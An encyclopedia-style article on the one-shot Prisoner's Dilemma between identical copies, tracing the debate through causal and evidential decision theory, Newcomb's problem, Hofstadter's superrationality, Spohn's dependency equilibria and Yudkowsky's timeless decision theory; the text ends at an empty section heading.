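# Logical correlation between copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the origins of updateless decision theory

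## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the case of identical players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Game theorists usually conclude that rational players who meet only once will defect. This conclusion is harder to accept when the players are copies of each other, such as two runs of one computer program, because copies in the same situation make the same move. Philosophers have disputed since the 1970s whether this gives a player a reason to cooperate. From the early 2000s, Wei Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Vladimir Nesov and others discussed the question on internet forums, often with artificial agents in mind. Their discussions led to updateless decision theory, a family of theories that evaluate choices using the agent's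 prior probabilities, without first updating them on what the agent has observed.

### The game and the argument for defecting

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the Prisoner's Dilemma. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) attributes the story about prisoners to Albert Tucker. In the story, a prosecutor puts two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Game theorists call confessing "defecting" and staying silent "cooperating".

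Any payoffs in the right order will do. The numbers below come from an example Dai posted in August 2009 in reply to Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) on the discussion forum LessWrong. Row's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so Row doesn't need to know which one Column chooses. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same reasoning applies to Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 5 each by cooperating.

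The payoffs stand for everything the players care about, including any concern for each other. If Row added three tenths of Column's payoff to her own, she would get 6.5 for cooperating and 6 for defecting against a cooperator, and 1.8 for cooperating and 1.3 for defecting against a defector. Cooperation would then dominate, as it would at any weight above one fifth with these numbers, and Row would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The puzzle about copies concerns players who want only the highest payoff for themselves.

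Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only her own move. If both cooperate, either player can raise her payoff from 5 to 6 by defecting. If only one cooperates, she can raise hers from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who alone switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0.

Row can use the dominance argument knowing only her own payoffs, and much of its appeal is that she does not need to form any opinion about Column. Standard treatments of game theory assume more. They take the players' rationality to be common knowledge, meaning that each is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

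All of this applies to a one-shot game, which is played once and doesn't affect the players' later dealings. In a repeated game, players can retaliate. Suppose that Column cooperates until Row defects, and defects in every round after that. Row gains 1 by defecting today (6 instead of 5) but loses 4 in every later round (1 instead of 5), so a selfish player has a reason to cooperate if the game is likely enough to continue. Reputation works in a similar way, through third parties who hear what Row did. John Nash distinguished between one-shot and repeated games early on, in comments on a draft of Flood's report. The two colleagues had not always defected over their hundred rounds, and Nash pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Any reason copies have to cooperate in the one-shot game must be something other than fear of retaliation or a bad reputation.

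### Two identical programs

The argument so far takes no account of who Column is. Suppose that both players are computer programs. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes such a player as a program with source code S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. S is the program's text, X is a bit string containing all of its memories and sensory data, and Y is its decision. The program's decision algorithm is the procedure that the code carries out, seen as a mathematical function from inputs to choices.

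Two such programs, one playing Row and the other Column, run in separate rooms and cannot signal each other. They have the same source code and receive the same input, which includes the rules of the game and the fact that the other program is identical. Because they are deterministic, their code and input determine their output, so both make the same choice. The top right and bottom left cells of the table, where one cooperates and the other defects, therefore cannot occur. Either both programs cooperate and get 5 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

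The dominance argument compares payoffs within each column, 6 against 5 on the left and 1 against 0 on the right. Two identical programs make the same move, so they cannot reach the cells worth 6 and 0. They can reach only the cells worth 5 and 1, and that comparison favours cooperation. The appeal to Nash equilibrium has the same problem. It rules out mutual cooperation because a player could gain by changing her move alone, which neither program can do.

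The argument for defection is that nothing in one room affects the other, so Column's program returns its output without any input from Row's. If that output is held fixed, Row's program gets 1 more by defecting, whichever output it is. The case has stayed controversial because both lines of reasoning start from true descriptions of the set-up.

Because the program is deterministic, it has only one output on the given input. Only one of the two diagonal cells will therefore come about, and the other is as unreachable as the two off-diagonal cells. Soares and Fallenstein raise this difficulty in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* for a single deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment, with no copy involved. The procedure will select one particular action, and at first sight it is unclear what it means to ask what "would happen"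 if it selected another. Anyone who compares 5 with 1, or 6 with 5, needs some answer to that question.

The two programs are guaranteed to make the same move only if they receive the same input and cannot randomize. A single function can return different outputs for different inputs, so the programs might make different moves if one's input included the words "room 1" and the other's "room 2". Programs that randomized independently could also make different moves, but with these payoffs they would gain nothing by randomizing. If each cooperates with probability q, independently of the other, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 4q, which is highest when both cooperate for certain.

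### Causal and evidential decision theory

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong in everyday cases too. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun without studying, and that not studying is therefore the better option. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of whether she studies. Schwarz puts her chance of passing at 90 percent if she studies and 20 percent if she does not. He values a pass without fun at 1, a failure without fun at −8, a pass with fun at 5 and a failure with fun at −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has one of −0.6.

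So the states of the world in a dominance argument have to be independent of the acts, and theorists disagree about which kind of independence to require. The choice makes no difference for the student, since studying both causes success and is evidence of it, but it matters for the identical programs. Column's output is causally independent of Row's but not probabilistically independent, because anyone who learned one output would know the other. Dependence that arises because two outputs result from the same computation, not because one causes the other, is called logical correlation.

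The two main theories of rational choice part company here. Both tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, and both compute it as a weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. They differ in the weights. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant state s conditional on the act A:

EU(A) = Σ P(s | A) × U(A and s)

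Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with one that follows only the act's causal influence. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 to use the probability of a subjunctive conditional, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed his proposal in 1978:

EU(A) = Σ P(if A were done, s would hold) × U(A and s)

Other versions of CDT avoid subjunctive conditionals. David Lewis, for instance, averaged over hypotheses about how the agent's acts causally affect the things she cares about. These versions agree in ordinary cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and also about Newcomb's problem, described below.

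To apply CDT to the identical programs, let p be the probability that Row's program assigns to Column's cooperating. Row's act has no causal influence on Column's, so p stays the same whichever act Row considers. The calculation is then short:

- Cooperate: 5p + 0(1 − p) = 5p
- Defect: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 5p + 1

For every value of p, defecting has an expected payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein get the same gap with slightly different payoffs, 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. They also describe the calculation as an operation on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, CDT cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action to the value under consideration and traces the effects forward. No arrow runs from Row's action to Column's, so Column's action does not change. The result can look odd,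 because with p at one half CDT assigns 2.5 to cooperating and 3.5 to defecting, although Row knows that its actual payoff will be either 5 or 1.

EDT lets the probabilities move with the act. Given that Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 1, and given that Row defects, Column defects with probability 1:

- Cooperate: 5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 5
- Defect: 6 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

EDT therefore recommends cooperating. The formula works only if Row's program assigns each act a probability above zero before it chooses, because the usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition.

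EDT can recommend cooperating even if Column is not a perfect copy of Row. If Row is confident to degree r that Column's move will match hers, whichever move she makes, cooperating has an expected utility of 5r and defecting 6 − 5r, so EDT recommends cooperating when r exceeds 0.6. In Schwarz's example, the chance of a match is 80 percent. Each suspect gets 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets 8 years. The expected sentence is 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 years for confessing. CDT still recommends confessing, because it shortens the sentence whatever the partner does.

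Defenders of CDT accept that cooperating would be good news for Row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT calls cooperation with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign that the other player cooperates but does nothing to bring that about. Defenders of EDT answer that an agent should go by the payoff she can expect given each action, which against a copy is 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

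### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have debated the two theories mostly through a different example, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and Nozick (1969) first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A being whose predictions are almost always right has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because two-boxing yields $1,000 more under either prediction and the choice comes too late to affect what is in the opaque box. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. For a player who is 95 percent confident in the prediction, the expected payoffs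 are $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. The prediction has the same role as the other program's move in the game between copies. Lewis (1979) argued that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma between like-minded people faces a Newcomb problem.

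## The symmetry argument for cooperating, and its critics

No two people are as alike as two runs of one program. Some writers have nevertheless argued that common knowledge of rationality already gives each player a reason to cooperate, with no need for copies. Their argument has five steps:

1. Both players reason perfectly, have the same information and face the same payoffs, and both know this.
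2. Players who are alike in these ways make the same choice.
3. So either both will cooperate or both will defect.
4. Each prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
5. So each should cooperate.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares the players to two good students who get the same answer because they are working out the same sum. He traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport's *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966), where Rapoport did not press it strongly. Rapoport later preferred another resolution, in which players choose rules for responding to each other's moves. The philosopher Lawrence Davis took up the argument again in 1977. He relied on the premise that two people in the same decision situation act in the same way, which Spohn (2007) calls the "mirror principle" in *Dependency Equilibria*. The two prisoners are in the same situation because the story is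 symmetrical.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter gave the argument its best-known form in a June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, collected in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). If reasoning dictates an answer to the dilemma, he argued, then every ideal reasoner will arrive at that answer independently, just as two students working separately will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Once a player sees this, she knows that the rational players will either all cooperate or all defect, so she only has to ask which of the two she would prefer.

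This works only if each player is rational, relies on the others to be rational, relies on them to rely on everyone else, and so on. Hofstadter calls such players "superrational". He never published a full theory of superrationality. In an AI Alignment Forum entry on the subject, Abram Demski and others infer from his examples the principle that, in a symmetric game, a player should reason as if they controlled both players' policies.

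Hofstadter knew that this could sound like a belief in voodoo, and he blamed the word "choose". Two schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13 work out the answer rather than choose it. Before she has finished, the girl can already say that if she gets 49, the boy will get 49 too, and that if she gets 39, so will he. She can say this without supposing that her answer causes his.

Hofstadter applied the same reasoning to a player who has the others' answers in front of her in sealed envelopes. He argued that whatever logic leads her to defect has already led the others to defect, and that the same goes for cooperating. He therefore rejected the argument that she may as well defect because the answers are already fixed. If she changes her mind, she changes only her opinion of what is in the envelopes, just as a child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 at the last moment now expects the other children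 to have written 39.

### Hofstadter's letter to his friends

Hofstadter tried the idea out on twenty friends, with prize money from the magazine. Each was to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would earn $95. Hofstadter asked them to consult no one and to aim only at getting as much money as possible for themselves.

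Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. The last column of the table shows what a player would have earned by changing her move while the other nineteen kept theirs.

| Move | Players | Each earned | After switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | $15 | $39 |
| Defect | 14 | $43 | $18 |

Most of the defectors Hofstadter quotes relied on dominance. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision and wanted to cooperate, but he could not justify it, because his move would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do in the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The cooperators disappointed Hofstadter almost as much, because their reasons had nothing to do with symmetry. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating than about $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner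 did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

Scott Buresh came closest to the symmetry argument but still defected. He assumed that the others would think as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that with that many cooperators, defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. He had used his similarity to the others to predict their moves, but treated those moves as fixed when choosing his own. Hofstadter objected that anyone who calculates this way will defect, however many cooperators he predicts.

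Twenty intelligent people who received the same letter did not choose alike, so the second step of the argument was false of them. Hofstadter later wished he had added a paragraph to the letter stressing that everyone was rational and that everyone knew it. In his September column he correctly pointed out that the defectors earned $43 each, less than the $57 they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. But any one of them would have lost $25 by switching to cooperation while the others' choices stayed the same. Hofstadter's argument depends on the comparison with $57, which is relevant only to a player whose move is correlated with the others' moves.

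### Whether rational players must choose alike

Perfect reasoners in the same situation do not always make the same choice. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no rule about which side to take. They are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Neither side is better, so the drivers have no reason to choose one over the other, and they may well collide even if both are perfectly rational. Hofstadter's comparison with division holds only where reasoning leads to exactly one answer.

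Both sides claim that rationality singles out one choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they may be right. A game theorist who thinks it is irrational to choose a dominated act can accept that rational players choose alike, and concludes that they all defect. Howard points out that the assumption that players know each other to be rational has no clear meaning until someone defines "rational". Supporters of the symmetry argument cannot put cooperating into the definition, because they are trying to prove that cooperating is rational. Symmetry shows only that two such players either both cooperate and get 5 each or both defect and get 1 each.

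Hofstadter himself described how likeness can work against cooperation, using an example from an argument with his friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems the obvious choice until a player notices a slight doubt about the others. If she is typical, they all have the same doubt, which gives her reason for a larger one, and so on until pushing looks like the only sensible choice. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". If each of the other nineteen pushes independently with a probability of about 11 percent, the expected payoff from holding back falls to $100, the same as the payoff from pushing.

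In some other games, the players lose if they all do the same thing. Hofstadter imagines an oil trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to twenty people if exactly one of them sends him a telegram. Nobody wins if they all send one or if none of them does. His superrational players each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. Exactly one of them sends a telegram with a probability of a little under 38 percent, so each player's chance of winning is just under 2 percent. The players all follow the same procedure, but the dice let them act differently. With the standard payoffs, randomizing offers no such advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

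Identical programs avoid most of these difficulties. Their choices match even if the code is badly written, so the argument doesn't depend on defining rationality or trusting the other player to be rational. Even then, the last step of the argument, from matching choices to the advice to cooperate, is still disputed.

### Lewis on why matching choices are not enough

David Lewis accepted that like-minded prisoners might be certain to decide alike, but still held that each should defect. His 1979 argument that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem depends on splitting each payoff into two parts. With the standard payoffs, Row's total is 5 if Column cooperates or nothing if Column defects, plus 1 if she herself defects, whatever Column does. The player in Newcomb's problem likewise gets $1,000,000 if the being predicted one-boxing, plus $1,000 if she also takes the transparent box, whatever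 the being predicted.

Lewis answered the objection that the prisoners' story lacks a predictor by arguing that nobody has to make a prediction in advance. The story only needs some process, before, during or after the player's choice, whose outcome could serve as a basis for predicting it. A like-minded partner deciding in the next cell is such a process, and an exact replica would be an excellent one. The process doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose that a player's move matches her partner's with probability r, whichever move she makes, and that the prizes are those in Newcomb's problem. EDT then gives cooperating an expected value of $1,000,000r and defecting one of $1,000,000(1 − r) + $1,000. Cooperating has the higher expected value when r exceeds 0.5005, so even a slight resemblance between the prisoners makes EDT's recommendation differ from CDT's.

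Lewis argued for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason: the player's choice has no causal effect on what the predictor or the other player does. Greater similarity between the players makes each more confident about what the other will do, but it doesn't affect his argument because it gives neither any influence over the other's choice.

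A cooperator can accept everything Lewis says about the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem and still draw the opposite conclusion. If the two problems are the same, one-boxing and cooperating with a sufficiently similar partner are either both right or both wrong, so anyone convinced that one-boxing is right should also cooperate. Lewis's reason for defecting will persuade only those who already think that an agent should compare acts by their effects.

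### Binmore's "fallacy of the twins"

In *Game Theory*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) says he thinks the symmetry argument contains a simple mistake. He grants that two rational people facing the same problem will choose the same action, but argues that it does not follow that Column will match whatever Row does. Column is rational, and one of the two moves is irrational, so Column will make the rational move even if Row does not. To compare 5 with 1, Row has to imagine Column matching each of her two possible moves, including the irrational one.

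The objection has force even if cooperating is rational. Two rational players will then cooperate and get 5 each. But if Row defects, the rational Column still cooperates, and Row gets 6. A player who cooperates only because rational players do would therefore gain by being irrational once, which is awkward for a theory of rationality.

Binmore finds the same mistake in a common argument for voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so pundits tell people to count the votes of everyone who thinks as they do. If 10,000 others think like a particular voter, their votes together may well decide the election. Binmore answers that none of the 10,000 will change their minds about voting if she stays at home.

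Hofstadter would agree that nobody's mind changes, as his example of the envelopes shows. His claim is about what a player should believe about the others while she is still deciding. She doesn't yet know which move is rational, so she can't rule out either of Column's moves. She can say only that if she reasons correctly, Column will reach the same answer. This reply is good while she is reasoning but weaker once she has finished, because she then knows what Column will do and may wonder why she shouldn't take the extra 1.

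Copies have a better reply. Two rational people have a standard in common, and one of them can fall short of it alone. Two deterministic programs with the same code and the same input have no such freedom, since any mistake, last-minute temptation or clever second thought in one of them also occurs in the other. Row's program cannot be irrational once while Column's stays rational. (Yudkowsky later restated superrationality along these lines, with a shared computation in place of shared rationality.)

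Binmore also addresses copies, and argues that they are not playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. He allows that genetically identical twins would be right to cooperate if the question were which inherited behaviour best promotes biological fitness, but he says that this game would have only one player. He takes independent choice to be part of the definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so any correlation between the two choices makes it a different game. He thinks the symmetry argument analyses that other game correctly.

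Howard disputes the claim that there is only one player. Two programs could have different memories and share almost no code except the subroutine they use in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it would be strange to call them a single individual. They also lack the kind of common interest that close relatives might have, which would change the payoffs and remove the dilemma. His programs keep the original payoffs, and each would still get its highest payoff by being the only defector.

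Whether such programs are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the simplest form of the game by its two players, their two moves and the order of the payoffs, and copies can meet all of these conditions. The label matters little, though, because even if two copies are playing some other game, each still has to choose a move, and Binmore's definition does not determine which.

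Binmore makes a similar charge against Newcomb's problem. In his version, Bob fills the boxes and Alice chooses between them. He argues that the story contradicts itself because Alice must move after Bob, Bob must know what she will choose, and Alice must have more than one choice. Howard, however, describes a case that comes close to meeting all three conditions. A program on a fast computer works out what a program on a slow computer will do, then makes the same move. The slow program effectively faces Newcomb's problem, and it does best by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein raised the difficulty of whether a deterministic agent like this has "more than one choice", but that difficulty applies to defectors as much as to cooperators.

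### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

Most game theorists would still object that mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn answered this by changing the concept of equilibrium. He had the idea in the early 1980s, put it aside because he doubted it made sense, and published it in 2003.

Spohn begins with a probability distribution p over the possible pairs of moves, which stands for what the players believe about each other. In a Nash equilibrium the two moves are independent, so Row's probability for each of Column's moves stays the same whatever she does herself. A dependency equilibrium drops this requirement. Let u(i, k) be Row's payoff when she plays i and Column plays k. The distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if every move i that Row makes with positive probability satisfies the following condition for every alternative j, and if the corresponding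 condition holds for Column:

Σ p(k | i) × u(i, k) ≥ Σ p(k | j) × u(j, k)

The sums run over Column's moves k. Each side is Row's expected payoff conditional on her making a particular move, as EDT requires. Her probabilities for Column's moves may therefore change when she considers a different move.

The game theorist Robert Aumann had already allowed for dependence between players in his correlated equilibrium, but his concept works differently. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of moves from p and tells each player only her own part. If the mediator tells Row to play i, she asks whether she could gain by playing j while Column's probabilities remain those that go with i:

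Σ p(k | i) × u(i, k) ≥ Σ p(k | i) × u(j, k)

An example with the standard payoffs shows the difference. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.3, both defect with probability 0.3, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.2. If Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 0.6, so Row expects 5 × 0.6 = 3. If Row defects, Column cooperates with probability 0.4, so she expects 6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. Neither move is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because if the mediator tells Row to cooperate and she defects instead, she expects 6 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 4 rather than 3. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one correlated equilibrium, in which both players defect.

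If both players are certain to cooperate, Row's expected payoff given that she defects is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Spohn therefore treats this case as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every outcome has a positive probability. In one such sequence, each mixed outcome has probability 1/n², mutual defection has probability 1/n, and mutual cooperation has the rest. As n grows, mutual cooperation becomes practically certain. The mixed outcomes become unlikely much faster than mutual defection does, so given that Row defects, Column almost certainly defects too. Row's expected payoff approaches 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so mutual cooperation passes the test.

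Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one. Spohn shows that no dependency equilibrium of the game is better for either player than mutual cooperation. But the players cannot work out from his definition which equilibrium they are in. Under the definition, two players can cooperate without either expecting to do better by defecting, provided they believe that their moves depend on each other strongly enough. With the standard payoffs, Column must be at least 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate if Row cooperates than if Row defects. The definition gives no reason to believe that the moves are dependent in this way.

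Game theorists have tended to regard beliefs of this kind as magical thinking, since neither player's move affects the other's. In the later paper *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus reply that causal independence does not imply probabilistic independence, because two events can be correlated through a common cause. The prisoners may have committed crimes together for years, and each can bring expectations formed in that time into the cell. An opponent can answer that a free choice has no outside cause, and that someone deciding what to do should treat her act as unconnected to whatever came before. Spohn and colleagues reject this because, on the usual picture, an act results from the agent's beliefs and desires, which have causes of their own.

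This explains how a rational player could expect a correlation, but a defender of CDT can accept this, because a common cause gives Row evidence about Column's move but no influence over it. Spohn also says that the players remain free to break the connection, and that they defect if they break it. A player who expected to be the only one to break it would gain by doing so. Exact copies could not expect this, because whatever led one to break the connection would lead the other to do the same.

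### How people play when they know the other's move

Hofstadter's friends had to choose without knowing what anyone else had done. In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested how much this matters. Participants played a series of games, including several one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, each against a different opponent. In some of the dilemmas, they learned the opponent's move before choosing their own.

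| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% |

A wish to be fair or to return a favour does not explain this pattern. People with that motive should cooperate most when they know that the other player has cooperated, but participants were more than twice as likely to cooperate when they did not know the other's choice. Many of them must have been disposed to defect if they learned the other's choice, whatever it was, and to cooperate if they did not. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people who are still uncertain do not think through the two cases separately, and tend to act as though their own choice could influence the other player's. They called this "quasi-magical thinking" because they doubted that anyone really believed in such an influence.

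People who follow EDT and think that others resemble them would also produce this pattern. While the opponent's move is unknown, a player's own choice is evidence about it. Once she knows the move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, and EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people infer others' choices from their own, but it cannot show whether they are right to do so. A defender of CDT will say that anyone who would defect after learning the other's move, whatever it was, should also defect without knowing it, and that more than a third of the participants made a mistake. A defender of EDT will say that this principle holds only when the other's move is independent of one's own, and that independence is missing here, as it was for the student who decided not to study.

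Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, reports that somewhat more than half of all subjects cooperate in their first Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks the game reminds them of everyday life, where they meet the same people again and can punish those who cheat. With practice against a new opponent each time, most of them stop cooperating. Surveys of related experiments on contributions to a common fund found that about 90 percent of subjects ended up contributing nothing. Binmore thinks such learning shows what the game's incentives really are. But these subjects were playing strangers, whose moves did not depend on the same reasoning as their own, so they learned very little about which move would do better against a copy.

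## What makes two decisions logically correlated

To extend the argument about copies to other players, we need an account of when two decisions come from the same reasoning. Yudkowsky offered an early one in an online discussion with Dai in the early 2000s. He suspected that superrationality would be much more common among minds more advanced than ours, and Dai replied that game theorists did not generally accept it as a principle of choice. Yudkowsky answered with a principle he called the "Golden Law", after the Golden Rule.

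He began with the idea that a decision process is a mathematical pattern that many physical systems, even far apart, can carry out. The descriptive part of the law is that a decision in one place correlates with the decisions of every mathematically similar process elsewhere. The normative part is that an agent should calculate an act's utility by assuming that all sufficiently similar processes produce the same act. A player who faces a sufficiently similar mind in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore compares 5 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates even if she is entirely selfish.

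The Golden Law doesn't specify how similar two processes have to be. It also requires an agent to calculate utility given that she performs the act, which sounds like EDT. Yudkowsky later developed a different calculation, timeless decision theory (TDT), based on an example about calculators.

### Two calculators

Suppose that two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to multiply 123 by 456. Someone knows the exact physical state of both machines but has not done the multiplication herself. If she then learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too, even before light could have travelled between the planets, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Her inference does not depend on either display affecting the other.

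An ordinary common cause doesn't explain the correlation either. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) contrasts the calculators with a pair of envelopes. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one in an envelope to Neptune and the other in an envelope to Mongolia. At each place, another person rolls a second die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two sums are correlated, because a high number on the slips raises both. But anyone who already knows the number on the slips learns nothing about one sum from the other. Statisticians say that the common cause "screens off" the two effects from each other. In causal graphs generally, if neither of two events causes the other, they should be independent once one knows everything in the past that affects both.

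The displays are correlated for the person who examined the calculators, even though she knows everything of this kind and by the rule they should be independent for her. Yudkowsky shows that she would lose money by betting as if they were independent. His example is a harder multiplication, 678 × 987, with the hint that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. Suppose she gives each answer a probability of one half. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25 percent chance that the first calculator showed 669,186 and the second 669,168, so a ticket paying $100 in that case would be worth $25. She should not pay even 10 cents for it, because two working calculators will not give different answers to the same question.

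She is uncertain about a piece of mathematics, and this uncertainty remains however closely she inspects the machines. Yudkowsky calls this logical uncertainty and represents it by adding a node to the causal graph for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. The new node behaves like a common cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, she would treat the displays as evidence about the correct result and use that to predict a fourth display. The node describes how her uncertainty about one display relates to her uncertainty about the other. Yudkowsky warns against taking the diagram to mean that a number outside space acts on the displays.

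Logical correlation therefore depends on what someone knows. A person who has already done the multiplication expects 56,088 on both displays, so she learns nothing about one by looking at the other. The correlation exists for someone who knows which computations the two machines perform but doesn't yet know the result. A program that is still deciding what to do in the Prisoner's Dilemma is in the same position, because it knows which computation it and its copy perform but doesn't yet know the result.

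Decisions can often match without being correlated. Two biased coins that each land heads 90 percent of the time will match in 82 percent of tosses, but you learn nothing about one from seeing the other land. The same can be true of two players who both usually cooperate. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld describes the reverse case. If two similar agents make the same decision every time, their past moves don't vary and so show no correlation. But someone who had not yet seen either agent decide would learn a lot about one from the other, and this is the correlation Oesterheld means, one between degrees of belief.

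### Timeless decision theory

TDT tells an agent to choose as though she were setting the output of the abstract computation she carries out, wherever anything carries it out. Its formula for expected utility resembles the one for CDT, but the supposition concerns the computation instead of the physical act:

EU(A) = Σ P(if this computation's output were A, o would result) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, and the probabilities take into account everything else the agent knows. "This computation" is the calculation the agent is performing, so the formula refers to itself. This does not cause an endless loop, because the agent assumes each possible output in turn and does not have to simulate herself to find out which one she will produce.

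For the two identical programs, with source code S and input X, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Row's program draws a causal graph of the game. It adds a node L for the output of S on input X, which it does not yet know, with arrows from L to its own move and to Column's.
2. It takes as given what it knows about the starting point, namely that both machines run S and receive X. This screens off other possible links between the moves, such as the fact that the same firm built both machines.
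3. It sets L to "cooperate" and follows the arrows. Both programs cooperate, and Row gets 5. It then sets L to "defect". Both programs defect, and Row gets 1.
4. It returns "cooperate". Column's program has done the same calculation and returns "cooperate" as well.

CDT would make the change one step later, at Row's physical move, cutting the arrow from L to that move and leaving the probability of Column's move unchanged. Yudkowsky objects that the agent then imagines one computation having two different outputs, as if 678 × 987 were 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

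A defender of CDT can reply that TDT also requires agents to imagine impossible worlds. If S in fact returns "cooperate", a world in which it returns "defect" is just as contradictory. Yudkowsky accepts this, but he says an agent using CDT can see while she deliberates that the world she imagines is impossible, whereas an agent using TDT doesn't yet know which of the worlds she considers are impossible, because she hasn't finished deciding. This is his account of what it means for a deterministic program to consider what would happen if it chose differently. It explains why the program can consider both outputs without an obvious contradiction, but not what else it should suppose along with each output.

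EDT also recommends cooperating with a copy, so this case does not show why an agent should set the node L instead of conditioning on her act. Yudkowsky's reason comes from a different problem, in which a gene makes people likely to die of throat abscesses and also inclined to chew gum. Gum gives some protection. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of those who chew gum die, against 99 percent of those who don't, and among everyone else the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Since most people who chew gum carry the gene, deciding to chew it is evidence of carrying the gene, and a simple version of EDT recommends against it even though refusing gum does not remove the gene.

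In Yudkowsky's graph, the gene affects which computation a person carries out, but no arrow leads from the computation's output back to the gene. Setting the output to "chew" therefore leaves the probability of having the gene unchanged, and TDT recommends chewing. A copy's move, however, depends on the computation's output, so it changes when the agent sets that output. The agent cannot causally influence the gene or the copy's move, and both are correlated with her decision, but only the copy's move is logically correlated with it in the sense relevant to TDT.

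### Whether a program controls its distant twin

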